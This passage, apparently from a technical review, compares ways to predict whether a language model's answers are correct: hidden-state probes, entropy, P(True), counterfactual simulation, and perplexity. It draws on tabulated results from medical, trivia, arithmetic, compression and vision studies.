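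A probe learns whatever correlated with success in its training data, including features unrelated to success elsewhere. Suppose a hidden state encodes two numbers, $a$, which measures how strongly the model recalls a fact, and $b$, which is 1 for questions about sport and 0 otherwise. If the model did well on sport in the training data, the probe may learn the score $a + 2b$. Suppose the model is no better at sport than at other subjects in the new data. The probe would then give a wrong answer about sport with $a = 0.5$ a score of 2.5, which is higher than the 1.5 it would give a right answer about chemistry with $a = 1.5$.

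Some changes harm only the threshold. If a new format adds the same vector $\delta$ to every hidden state, a linear probe with weights $w$ gives

$$w^\top(h + \delta) = w^\top h + w^\top\delta$$

so every score moves by the same amount. The ranking survives, but the old threshold is in the wrong place.

Because entropy has no fitted weights, it has no training data for new questions to differ from, as Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) point out in *Semantic Entropy Probes*. The threshold for accepting answers may still need to change. With two possible answers, the entropy over answers can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while ten equally likely answers give 2.30. Accepting answers with entropy below 1.0 nats might be sensible for open questions, but it would mean accepting every answer to a yes-or-no question, even when the model is guessing. Entropy can also become worse at ranking answers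 if the language model becomes overconfident on unfamiliar prompts.

### One medical question in four styles

When a probe fails on a new dataset, the cause could be the wording, the topic or how the wrong answers were written. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), a different group from the one that studied physics problems, tried to separate these causes in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*. They took 500 questions from MedQA, which is modelled on the US medical licensing exam, and paired each with its correct answer and one wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rewrote every pair four times, in the style of a textbook, a patient, a clinical note and a casual internet post. A question about the most frequent cause of right-sided heart failure became "Most common etiology R-sided HF?" in the clinical note.

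The model had to answer Yes or No to whether a supplied answer was medically correct. A linear probe was trained on the hidden state at the end of the question, using the textbook versions of 400 questions. The probe predicts whether the supplied answer is true, not whether the model's own answer will be right. The table gives AUROCs on the other 100 questions.

| Style | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mean |
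|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook (as in training) | 0.733 | 0.768 | 0.795 | 0.802 | 0.775 |
| Patient | 0.740 | 0.735 | 0.707 | 0.731 | 0.728 |
| Casual post | 0.661 | 0.701 | 0.723 | 0.699 | 0.696 |
| Clinical note | 0.608 | 0.614 | 0.623 | 0.681 | 0.631 |

The average drop was 0.095, and clinical notes were the hardest style for every model. These figures understate the drop because the researchers used the test questions to pick the best layer for each style. When they chose the layer using only textbook questions, as someone with no other data would have to, the average drop was 0.160.

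Training on a mixture of all four styles raised the scores on the three other styles by 0.061 on average and lowered those on textbook questions by at most 0.033. The textbook probe also worked to some extent on 84 questions that real patients posted on Reddit, with AUROCs of 0.695 for Qwen and 0.680 for Llama, but only 0.606 and 0.542 for the two Gemma models.

### New specialties and other exams

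Mishra and colleagues tested probes on new topics by training them on seven medical specialties and evaluating them on eight others, using five random splits of the specialties. They tested the MedQA probe on new exams by applying it, without retraining, to the medical questions in MMLU and to MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams.

| Test questions | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mean |
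|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same specialties as in training | 0.757 | 0.746 | 0.799 | 0.834 | 0.784 |
| New specialties | 0.705 | 0.735 | 0.783 | 0.789 | 0.753 |
| Same exam as in training (MedQA) | 0.737 | 0.770 | 0.795 | 0.801 | 0.776 |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 0.585 | 0.614 | 0.690 | 0.721 | 0.653 |
| MedMCQA | 0.520 | 0.555 | 0.564 | 0.603 | 0.561 |

The probe's score fell by 0.031 on average when it was tested on new specialties, though the change in single runs ranged from a loss of 0.120 to a gain of 0.058. The score fell by 0.12 on MMLU and 0.21 on MedMCQA, which left the probe close to guessing.

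Mishra and colleagues conclude that the probe is largely robust to wording, because the loss on MedMCQA was about twice the loss from new styles. But they tested the other exams with a layer chosen on textbook questions. When the layer was chosen the same way for new styles, the loss was 0.160, more than the loss on MMLU and not far below the loss on MedMCQA.

Part of the loss on other exams may also come from the rewriting. When Claude turned 100 MedMCQA questions into longer patient cases but left the answers unchanged, the AUROC stayed at 0.56. When it rewrote the answers too, the AUROC was 0.727, close to the score on MedQA, so the wording of the answers strongly affects the result. One known difference is that Claude tended to make correct answers longer than wrong ones. Word count alone had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77 on the rewritten MedQA data, but 0.52 on the original MedMCQA answers.

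Mishra and colleagues also trained and tested a probe on MedQA's original answers, where length doesn't help, and it had a mean AUROC of 0.653. The main probe had the same score on MMLU, so its apparent drop in score there could be mostly due to the loss of Claude's wording. They argue that length doesn't affect their comparisons because they built all the conditions in the same way, but the original MedMCQA answers had not been rewritten.

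There is little evidence on whether a more flexible probe carries over better or worse than a linear one. In the medical study, an MLP scored 0.037 higher than the linear probe on average, but their intervals overlapped in 15 of 16 cases. Liang and Wang report that their MLP also caught more errors than a linear probe on HealthBench, another set of medical questions, though the doubts about their other figures apply here too.

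### Where P(True) overtakes the probe

Mishra and colleagues compared the textbook probe with three output statistics: the mean entropy of the tokens in the model's reply, the share of three sampled replies that agreed with the greedy one, and P(True), here the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". The table shows AUROCs averaged over the four models.

| | Textbook | Patient | Casual post | Clinical note |
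|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, with training questions included for new styles | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Probe, new questions only | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.54 |

The published comparison uses the figures in the top row, which match an evaluation on all 500 questions. The probe was trained on textbook versions of 400 of them, which inflates its scores. Even so, P(True) beat the probe on clinical notes in all four models. Compared with the probe's scores on new questions, P(True) led by an average of 0.09 on clinical notes, and agreement among samples was also ahead. On patients' questions and casual posts, the probe kept its lead in the two Gemma models, while P(True) was ahead or about level in Qwen and Llama. The ranking changed mainly because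 the probe's scores fell far more on clinical notes than P(True)'s did.

Entropy did badly, but this test hardly suits it. Entropy measures how sure the model is of its verdict, so a model that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.99 has the same entropy, 0.056 nats, as one that gives "No" 0.99. Yet a wrong answer should get a confident "No". These results are therefore weak evidence about whether entropy predicts the model's own success on medical questions. The researchers tested the output statistics only on new styles, so we also don't know whether P(True) would have held up better than the probe on MedMCQA.

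The probe's scores were not comparable across styles. For Llama, the threshold that gave the highest accuracy was 0.64 for textbook questions, 0.97 for patients' questions, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for casual posts. The probe's calibration error averaged 0.341 over all models and styles. Refitting the scores with a logistic function on labelled examples reduced this to 0.135.

### From trivia to cities and arithmetic

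The medical probes judged answers that someone else had supplied. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested transfer when the target is the model's own success, which they predicted before the model wrote anything. Like the probe that Miglani and colleagues used to rank programs, theirs is the difference between the average hidden states of successes and failures:

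$$w = \mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \frac{(h - \mu)^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

where $\mu$ is the midpoint of the two averages. With so little to fit, 2,560 trivia questions gave results as good as 48,540.

They computed this direction on TriviaQA and applied it to five other sets of questions. They compared it with a classifier trained on the text of the same trivia questions and with asking the model how confident it was. The table shows AUROCs averaged over six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

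| Test questions | Direction from TriviaQA | Classifier on question text | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Mathematical word problems (GSM8K) | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

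The text classifier was slightly better on trivia, but its performance fell much more on the other sets, so the hidden states must contain information about success that carries over better than the subject of the question. However, Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence predicted its success at arithmetic better than the direction did (0.913 against 0.835), and the text classifier did better than the direction for Qwen on Olympic medals. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did not test entropy, log-probability or P(True), so we can't tell from their study whether output probabilities would have carried over as well.

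All three methods were close to guessing on GSM8K. The direction from TriviaQA worked well on simple sums, so arithmetic itself can't be the obstacle, although Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that factual recall and arithmetic reasoning may depend on different internal signals. A direction trained on GSM8K predicted success with 65% to 67% accuracy, compared with about 50% for the direction and threshold from TriviaQA. The hidden states therefore had some information about success on these problems, but in a different direction from the one learned from TriviaQA. The models solved only 11% to 44% of the problems, presumably because they answered without working through the steps, so the result may not apply to models that reason first.

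Some models replied "I don't know" even though the prompt pushed them to answer. The questions that got this reply scored even lower along the direction than questions the models tried and got wrong, so the direction may track something like confidence. However, the researchers counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer when they computed the averages, so the direction could have been fitted to detect these replies.

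Here too, a good ranking didn't guarantee a usable threshold. For Ministral 8B, the trivia direction ranked questions about cities with an AUROC of 0.840, but its accuracy on those questions was 50.0% with a threshold chosen on trivia. A direction and threshold computed on the city questions reached 77.4%.

### Training a probe to predict entropy

In 2024, Kossen and colleagues had tried to make probes carry over better by changing what they predict. Their target was semantic entropy, the entropy over groups of sampled answers with the same meaning, which Obeso and colleagues later used as a baseline. Two answers belong to the same group if a second language model judges that each implies the other. Writing $C$ for a group of answers $s$ with the same meaning,

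$$p(C \mid x) = \sum_{s \in C} p(s \mid x), \qquad H_{\text{SE}}(x) = -\sum_{C} p(C \mid x)\log p(C \mid x)$$

Kossen and colleagues drew ten answers to each question and estimated semantic entropy from the share that fell into each group. Drawing ten answers takes much more computation than drawing one, so they trained a linear probe to predict from one hidden state whether the semantic entropy would be high or low.

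They chose to predict semantic entropy rather than correctness for two reasons. First, one can compute semantic entropy for any question without reference answers. Second, uncertainty is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on facts outside it and on labels that may be wrong. A probe for correctness might learn which subjects the model is good at in the training data, like the invented probe that gave extra points for sport.

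The results fit this reasoning. On familiar tasks, the two kinds of probe had average AUROCs for predicting wrong answers that differed by at most 0.028 in six comparisons. When the researchers trained the probes on three question-answering datasets and tested them on a fourth, the entropy probes had higher averages in all six comparisons, by 0.022 to 0.105. Their lead was especially large on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions.

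On those unfamiliar tasks, however, neither probe matched the output statistics that use ten samples, which included semantic entropy itself, ordinary entropy and a version of P(True). The probe for semantic entropy approximates it with less compute, so it also tends to miss errors that a model repeats consistently. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its semantic entropy is zero.

More recent comparisons also favour untrained statistics on unfamiliar data. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) reports that probes were strong on familiar data, but on unfamiliar data none beat an untrained baseline called MSP, except a hybrid of a probe and an untrained statistic, for one model in one kind of test. In *From Signals to Transfer* (2026), probes on raw hidden states did well on familiar data, but probes on more structured features held up better when the data changed.

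### Features that the model uses to answer

Another approach is to choose more carefully which part of the hidden states to use. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, looked for features that affect the model's answer, on the theory that these should remain informative when irrelevant details change. One of their five tasks asks which country a city is in. Using prompts that Llama 3 8B answers correctly, they searched for a part of the hidden state that holds the country. They took the hidden state $h_{\text{base}}$ from one prompt and replaced this part with the same part from another:

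$$h_{\text{new}} = (I - P)\,h_{\text{base}} + P\,h_{\text{other}}$$

The matrix $P$ keeps only the chosen part. If the model now outputs the other prompt's country, the part has the expected effect.

To predict whether a new answer is right, Huang and colleagues copy this part from the new prompt into several prompts that the model is known to answer correctly. The score is the share of these prompts for which the model now gives the answer it gave to the new prompt. If the model answered "Japan" to the new prompt and gives "Japan" in nine out of ten cases after the copying, the score is 0.9. They call this method counterfactual simulation. They also trained an ordinary linear probe at the location the search had found.

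They then changed details that shouldn't matter, such as the currency sign in a question about prices, or added typing errors or a false option giving A as the correct answer. The table shows their average AUROCs over the five original tasks and over ten changed versions, two per task.

| | Original prompts | Changed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability of the first tokens | 0.80 | 0.72 |
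| Probe at the last token of the prompt | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Probe at the causally chosen location | 0.90 | 0.78 |

The ordinary probe beat log-probability by 0.08 on the original prompts but lost that lead on the changed ones. Its worst result was on a task where the model must output the name that appears only once in a sentence. When the researchers rephrased the prompt, the probe's score fell from 0.822 to 0.444, slightly worse than guessing, while log-probability's fell from 0.935 to 0.650. Moving the probe to the causally chosen location recovered some of the loss. Counterfactual simulation did better still and was the best method for eight of the ten changes.

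Log-probability also lost accuracy, although it has no training data of its own. One experiment shows how this can happen. Before asking which country a city was in, the researchers gave two example cities that were both in another country.

| Country of the two examples | Model's accuracy | AUROC of log-probability | AUROC of counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 89% | 0.903 | 0.932 |
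| India | 85% | 0.876 | 0.928 |
| Panama | 78% | 0.789 | 0.934 |
| Suriname | 72% | 0.693 | 0.931 |

The examples probably lead the model to repeat their country, possibly with high confidence. Counterfactual simulation barely changed, perhaps because the model does not store a copied country where it normally stores a recalled one.

Adjusting the probabilities on familiar data didn't make them better predictors on unfamiliar data. Dividing the logits by 2 before computing the probabilities slightly improved the ranking score on the original price questions, from 0.793 to 0.804, but lowered it from 0.631 to 0.498 after the currency sign changed.

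Counterfactual simulation requires several extra runs of the model and some knowledge of how the model solves the task. On MMLU, where the researchers could rely only on the multiple-choice format, log-probability did slightly better on the original questions, at 0.810 against 0.785 for counterfactual simulation. Huang and colleagues recommend output probabilities for tasks that mainly require memory and have a fixed answer format.

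### Before using a predictor in a new setting

It is hard to guess how much worse a predictor will do on unfamiliar data. By several surface measures, the patients' questions from Reddit differed more from MedQA than the other two exams did, yet for Qwen and Llama the probe did better on them than on MedMCQA. A user therefore needs labelled examples from the new setting, preferably the model's own answers, because invented wrong answers may differ from real mistakes in length or style.

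The user should choose the probe's layer beforehand, then score these examples with the probe, P(True) and the log-probability of the answer. The comparison should also include a simple measure such as answer length, since a probe that does no better than that measure may have learned little else. If the setting includes several kinds of text, the user should score each one separately. An average over the medical styles, for example, would have hidden the probe's failure on clinical notes.

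A small sample can reveal a large drop in a predictor's performance, but it can't show which of two similar predictors is better. With 100 questions and two answers to each, the interval for Llama's probe on textbook questions ran from 0.74 to 0.86, too wide to separate it from P(True). The threshold needs to be tested separately, on examples that weren't used to choose it. When there are too few labels for these tests, an untrained output statistic is usually safer for ranking answers, but a threshold from another setting may still accept almost all answers or almost none.

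## Predicting accuracy on a whole task

Someone choosing a model for a new kind of work may not need to know which answers will be wrong. It can be enough to know that the model will get about 80% of them right. The simplest way to estimate this is to predict the chance of success on each question and take the average. With $n$ questions and a prediction $\hat p(x_i)$ for each, the estimated accuracy is

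$$\hat A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat p(x_i)$$

Errors on single questions can cancel out in this average, as they did when a constant prediction of 0.5 forecast an exam result exactly. If each prediction is off by about 0.4 in an unpredictable direction, the average over 100 questions is off by only about 0.04. But averaging doesn't reduce an error that all the questions in a task share, so a signal can also work for single questions and fail for whole tasks.

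| | Scores on the easy task | Scores on the hard task | AUROC within each task | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor A | 0.90 for every answer | 0.40 for every answer | 0.5 | 0.90 and 0.40 |
| Predictor B | 0.85 if right, 0.75 if wrong | 0.95 if right, 0.85 if wrong | 1.0 | 0.84 and 0.89 |

Predictor A identifies only the task, which is enough to estimate the model's accuracy on each task exactly. Predictor B perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones within each task, but it ranks the tasks in the wrong order because it assigns higher confidence to every answer in the hard task.

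### Estimates for unfamiliar tasks

In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) estimated the accuracy of nine models with 3 to 20 billion parameters on maths and science benchmarks. They computed the entropy over the 20 most likely tokens at each step of an answer, summarised these entropies in ten numbers, and trained a random forest to predict from them whether the answer was right. They trained the forest on school and olympiad problems, then averaged its predictions on each of eight other benchmarks to estimate accuracy. The estimates were off by 3 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model. This error was almost unrelated to how well the forest ranked individual answers ($R^2$ below 0.1).

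The choice of training tasks mattered more. Training on two benchmarks of medium difficulty raised the errors to between 9 and 19 points, and training on a single benchmark gave every model a median error of at least 20 points. Predicting which tasks a model would do better on was easier than predicting its accuracy on each. After training on benchmarks of medium difficulty, the estimates for Gemma 3 4B had a correlation of 0.98 with its true accuracy but still missed by 14 points on average. A simpler method, which counts the answers whose highest entropy stays below a fitted threshold, had a median error of 8 points over all training sets, compared with 13 for the forest.

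In *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data*, Fu, Ye and colleagues (2023) compared output probabilities with hidden states as predictors of a model's accuracy on a whole dataset, using 91 datasets and OPT and LLaMA models. For the output probabilities, they sorted the model's confidence scores on all of a dataset's questions and kept evenly spaced percentiles. For the hidden states, they averaged the final-layer state at the last token over the questions and compressed the result to fewer numbers. They then used these descriptions as inputs to predictors trained on the model's known accuracy on other datasets.

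The average error in predicted accuracy was 6.27 points with confidence scores, 8.34 with hidden states and 7.36 with the two combined. The confidence-score and hidden-state predictors were both trained with labels, so training can't explain why confidence scores did better. Adding hidden states to the confidence scores increased the error, probably because there were few datasets to learn from, only 13 in one of the three collections. Averaging hidden states over a whole dataset may also destroy information that a probe on single questions could use.

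An error of a few points is also less impressive when a model's accuracy hardly varies between subjects, as was the case for OPT-6.7B on MMLU. The model averaged 26.7%, close to guessing. Always predicting the average accuracy of the training subjects gave an error of 3.5 points, slightly smaller than the best trained predictor's.

### Confidence on seven multiple-choice tasks

Another way to estimate accuracy is to mark a small sample of answers by hand. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, tested both approaches in an appendix to a study of how models lose old skills when they learn new ones. They used seven multiple-choice tasks: ARC-Challenge, BoolQ, C-STANCE, HellaSwag, MMLU, PIQA and WinoGrande. For question $i$ with $q$ options, the confidence is

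$$c_i = \max_k \frac{e^{-\ell_{ik}}}{\sum_{k'=1}^{q} e^{-\ell_{ik'}}}$$

where $\ell_{ik}$ is the model's loss on option $k$, which is lower for more probable options. Losses of 1, 2 and 3 on three options give a confidence of 0.67. The estimate of accuracy on a task is the mean confidence over its questions, with no training. The last four rows of the table show the average error when the researchers instead marked a few answers at random and used the share that were right.

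| | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, single answers | 0.681 | 0.756 | 0.787 |
| Calibration error, single answers | 0.331 | 0.238 | 0.069 |
| Rank correlation of confidence and accuracy, seven tasks | 0.679 | 0.607 | 0.857 |
| Gap between mean confidence and accuracy | 0.328 | 0.235 | 0.059 |
| Error after marking 1 answer | 0.399 | 0.343 | 0.263 |
| Error after marking 4 answers | 0.176 | 0.163 | 0.137 |
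| Error after marking 16 answers | 0.089 | 0.079 | 0.071 |
| Error after marking 64 answers | 0.046 | 0.043 | 0.037 |

Qwen3-4B has better confidence scores than Qwen3-1.7B on single answers but a lower rank correlation across tasks. Cho and colleagues conclude that better calibration doesn't guarantee a better ranking of tasks. That is true in principle, as predictor B shows, but seven tasks are very little evidence for it. If $d_j$ is the difference between a task's rank by confidence and its rank by accuracy, the rank correlation over seven tasks is

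$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{7\,(7^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{\sum_j d_j^2}{56}$$

The two correlations correspond to sums of 18 and 22, and swapping two tasks next to each other in the confidence ranking could produce the whole difference. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these figures. With seven tasks, a correlation must reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level, and only Qwen3.5-4B's does.

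The comparison with marking is more informative. For the two Qwen3 models, mean confidence was a worse guide than four marked answers. For Qwen3.5-4B, it was better than 16 marked answers but worse than 64. The error from marking hardly depends on the model, because it comes from sampling. If the true accuracy is $a$, the standard error after marking $n$ answers is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

which is 0.054 for an accuracy of 75% and 64 answers. Marking a few dozen answers is therefore hard to beat when somebody is able to mark them. Fu and colleagues' trained estimates were about as accurate, on average, as marking 40 answers per task.

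The Qwen3 models' gap for whole tasks is almost the same as their calibration error for single answers, which suggests that their confidence was too high by a similar amount on most tasks. If so, subtracting from their confidence a constant fitted on tasks with known accuracy would probably remove much of the error.

### Lower perplexity with fewer right answers

Developers often compare models by their perplexity on ordinary text, such as encyclopedia articles, which requires no questions or marking. Perplexity measures how probable the model found words that somebody else wrote, but accuracy on a multiple-choice question depends only on whether the right option scores higher than the others. Perplexity can therefore be a poor guide to accuracy, to a degree that depends on the task. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (Xu, 2026) reports results for compressed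 models from two families. The correlation between perplexity and accuracy ranged from 0.77 on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely ending for a passage, to 0.20 on the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ.

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, show how a less accurate model can have the lower perplexity. In their simplest case, a model chooses between two answers and always gives its choice the same probability $c$. When it is right, the correct answer has probability $c$, and when it is wrong, the correct answer has probability $1-c$. For a model with accuracy $a$, the log-perplexity (the logarithm of the perplexity) of the correct answers is

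$$L = -a\ln c - (1-a)\ln(1-c)$$

Take one model that is right 90% of the time with a confidence of 0.6, and another that is right 80% of the time with a confidence of 0.9:

$$L_1 = -0.9\ln 0.6 - 0.1\ln 0.4 = 0.551$$

$$L_2 = -0.8\ln 0.9 - 0.2\ln 0.1 = 0.545$$

Anyone who chose by perplexity would pick the second model, which makes twice as many mistakes. The first model has the higher perplexity because it is much less confident than it should be. For any given accuracy, $L$ is lowest when confidence equals accuracy, so good calibration lowers perplexity, as do right answers.

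Too much confidence has the opposite effect. The next table shows how accurate a model must be to match the first model's log-perplexity of 0.551.

| Confidence | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy needed | 90.0% | 79.7% | 88.2% | 92.0% |

A model that is right 91% of the time with a confidence of 0.999 would rank below the first model despite being more accurate. These figures illustrate the problem but don't measure its size, because real models are more confident about some answers than others.

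Veličković and colleagues also prove that if a Transformer with the usual position encodings can confidently copy a certain string of bits at any length, it will miscopy the string when one bit is changed, provided the string is long enough. The changed bit hardly affects the output, so the model writes the original bit instead. Log-perplexity hides this mistake because it averages over all the bits. Even if the correct bit had a probability of only 0.001, it would add just 0.0007 to the log-perplexity of a 10,000-bit string. In a test with Gemma 3 4B, the researchers compared strings of 0s with strings of 0s ending in a 1. As the strings grew, the two log-perplexities moved closer together, while the chance of copying the final 1 correctly collapsed.

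How well perplexity predicts accuracy depends on the data. The researchers trained a small model to judge whether a string of up to 16 bits has an odd number of ones, and saved a copy of it after every 100 training steps. On new strings of the same lengths, copies with lower perplexity tended to score higher (the correlation between log-perplexity and score was −0.94). On strings of 128 bits, much longer than any in training, copies with higher perplexity tended to score higher, and the copy with the best score had one of the worst perplexities.

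### Compressed models and numerical questions

Compression lets a model run with less memory or computation, and perplexity is often used to check whether it has harmed the model. In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026) compared perplexity with results on financial tasks after compressing Llama 3.1 8B in six ways. Four of the methods store the weights with fewer bits. The other two, SparseGPT and Wanda, prune the model by setting half of its weights to zero. The table gives each version's perplexity on encyclopedia text and its average scores on five classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, and on four sets of questions that mostly need calculation.

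| Version | Perplexity | Classification | Numerical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 7.22 | 65.4 | 62.7 |
| SmoothQuant | 7.33 | 65.6 | 61.9 |
| GPTQ | 7.49 | 64.7 | 57.2 |
| AWQ | 7.62 | 64.1 | 61.0 |
| RTN | 7.96 | 61.7 | 57.6 |
| SparseGPT | 9.57 | 51.8 | 44.4 |
| Wanda | 18.17 | 46.5 | 21.9 |

Perplexity ranks the six compressed versions correctly for classification. For numerical questions, it orders 13 of the 15 pairs of versions correctly. Both mistakes involve GPTQ, which has a lower perplexity than AWQ but scores 3.8 points worse, and whose score differs from RTN's by only 0.4 points. Ye and colleagues conclude that perplexity fails to rank the methods on these questions, but the failure is small. The correct ranking for classification depends on leaving out a sixth task, predicting stock movements, on which every version scored close to chance. If the average included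 that task, GPTQ would score slightly higher than SmoothQuant.

A more serious limitation is that perplexity does not show which abilities have declined. Wanda lost 19 points on classification and 41 on numerical questions, but its perplexity of 18.17 does not reveal that difference.

Numbers alone may not explain the difference. On the classification tasks, the researchers compared the probabilities of the possible labels, whereas on the numerical questions the model had to write an answer of up to 2,048 tokens. The most damaged pruned model reached that limit on about 45% of the questions, usually with repetitive or wandering text. Perplexity doesn't measure this failure directly, because the model predicts each next word of a text that a person wrote and never has to continue from its own mistakes.

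### Weaknesses of one model and of every model

An estimate of a model's accuracy can be good even if it contains no information specific to that model, because the same tasks tend to be hard for all models. Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, tested 27 open models on 11 kinds of task involving pictures, such as counting objects and reading charts. Task difficulty accounted for 44% of the variation in accuracy, the models' overall ability for 36%, and the strengths and weaknesses of particular models on particular tasks for the remaining 20%. On a subset of seven kinds, the average accuracy of the *other* models identified which of two kinds was harder for a given model 94% of the time, when pairs with larger differences were given more weight.

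To isolate how a model differs from the others, the researchers computed the partial correlation between its accuracy and a prediction of that accuracy, controlling for the other models' average accuracy. This correlation is zero if the prediction tracks only how hard the tasks are for models in general, and positive if it also tracks where the model does better or worse than the others' accuracy would suggest. GLM-4.6V-Flash, for example, correctly answered 76% of questions about small details in large pictures, compared with an average of 66% for the other models, and 52% of visual maths questions, compared with 57%.

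The researchers then tested whether hidden states contain this information before a model attempts any questions. They described a kind of task to the model with two example questions, asked how accurate it would be, and took the hidden state just before its reply. They trained a linear probe to predict the model's measured accuracy from this state. For this test, they divided the tasks more finely, into 31 kinds, and tested the probe only on kinds it had not been trained on. They also trained probes to predict each model's accuracy from the hidden states of two other models. The table gives the partial correlations with 95% intervals.

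| Accuracy of | Hidden states of Qwen3.5-9B | Hidden states of Gemma-4-31B | Hidden states of GLM-4.6V-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | −0.38 (−0.66 to −0.04) | −0.03 (−0.46 to 0.31) | −0.27 (−0.72 to 0.32) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.00 (−0.35 to 0.43) | −0.24 (−0.65 to 0.31) | −0.33 (−0.59 to 0.24) |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | −0.13 (−0.50 to 0.42) | 0.19 (−0.24 to 0.57) | 0.22 (−0.21 to 0.57) |

No interval lies above zero, so the probes detected nothing specific to the model whose accuracy they predicted. They may still have predicted its accuracy quite well by detecting tasks that are hard for every model, but Kim and Moon report only the partial correlations. The negative result for Qwen's own hidden states may come from how they split the tasks. When a probe has little useful information, it predicts close to the average accuracy on its training tasks, and that average is lower when the held-out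 tasks are ones the model is good at.

Each of these probes was trained on only about 23 kinds of task, although a hidden state contains thousands of numbers. For two of the three models, all but Qwen, the interval for the model's own hidden states is wide enough to include a partial correlation of 0.3. The researchers say that the hidden states could contain the information even though the probes did not detect it.

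There was more data on degraded pictures, with about 70 combinations of task and picture quality to train on each time. The probe on GLM's own hidden states had a partial correlation of 0.44 with GLM's accuracy (0.18 to 0.65). Probes on the other two models' hidden states predicted GLM's accuracy nearly as well, at 0.35 and 0.33, and the advantage of GLM's own states was only 0.09 (−0.11 to 0.28). There is much more data on the separate issue of whether a model's own hidden states have an advantage on single questions.

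Output probabilities did reveal weaknesses particular to a model once it had begun to answer. The researchers gave each model five questions of each kind and, without marking the answers, averaged the length-normalised probability of its replies. This measures the probability a model assigns to its own words, unlike perplexity on encyclopedia text. Over 26 open models and the original 11 kinds of task, the partial correlation averaged 0.26 (0.18 to 0.34), rising to 0.36 with all the questions. When the researchers instead used other models' probabilities on the same questions, it was −0.01. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, the figure was 0.46 with five questions per kind and 0.78 with all of them.

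The output probabilities had an advantage over the probes, because the researchers measured them while the model was answering real questions. A fair comparison would need probes on the hidden states from those same answers, which the study did not include. The probabilities are also too weak a signal to be of much practical use. The researchers simulated a user who sends the kinds of task a model is worst at to a stronger system. They scored different ways of ordering the tasks, so that a random order scored 0 and the true order scored 1. Ordering the tasks by the model's answer probabilities on all the questions scored 0.22, while ordering them by the other models' average accuracy scored 0.84.

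## Whether a model's own hidden states know more than another model's

A probe that predicts a model's success may only be detecting how hard the question is, which any capable reader can judge to some extent. Liu and colleagues' results for LLaMA 2 showed that another model's hidden states can even predict success better than the model's own.

We can conclude that a model's hidden states contain more than a judgement of difficulty only if a probe on them predicts the model's success better than a probe on another model's hidden states. Privileged knowledge is information about a model's success that its own hidden states contain and another model's do not. Kim and Moon found no clear sign of it when predicting success on whole kinds of picture task, but studies of single questions have far more data for training probes.

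### Borrowed hidden states

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The models answered questions from three factual sets (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two maths sets (MATH and GSM1K, a set of school word problems). The researchers stored each model's hidden state at the last token of every question, at every fifth layer.

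To predict whether Llama would be right, they trained one linear probe on Llama's hidden states and others on Gemma's and Qwen's. All of these probes learned from the same labels, which recorded whether *Llama's* answer was correct. Another probe used Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a model that turns text into vectors for search and doesn't answer questions. The own-model advantage is then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{own}} - \max\bigl(\text{AUROC}_{\text{borrowed}}\bigr)$$

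with each AUROC averaged over the layers. This comparison is fairer than most of those between probes and entropy, because both sides have labels and a few thousand numbers to learn from.

On the full sets of questions, Llama's and Qwen's own hidden states had no advantage over another model's. Gemma's led by about 0.02 on factual questions, but they were also usually the best outside states for predicting the other two models' success, so they may simply represent questions better. On maths, no model's own states had an advantage, and the embedding model did about as well.

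Much of the probes' performance seems to come from detecting how familiar the subject is. When the researchers replaced each question with a sentence listing only its names and nouns, probes on the target model's hidden states kept between 54% and 75% of their above-chance performance on the factual sets. They kept 76% on MATH, where words such as "eigenvalue" reveal the topic, but fell to chance on GSM1K.

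### How agreement can hide an advantage

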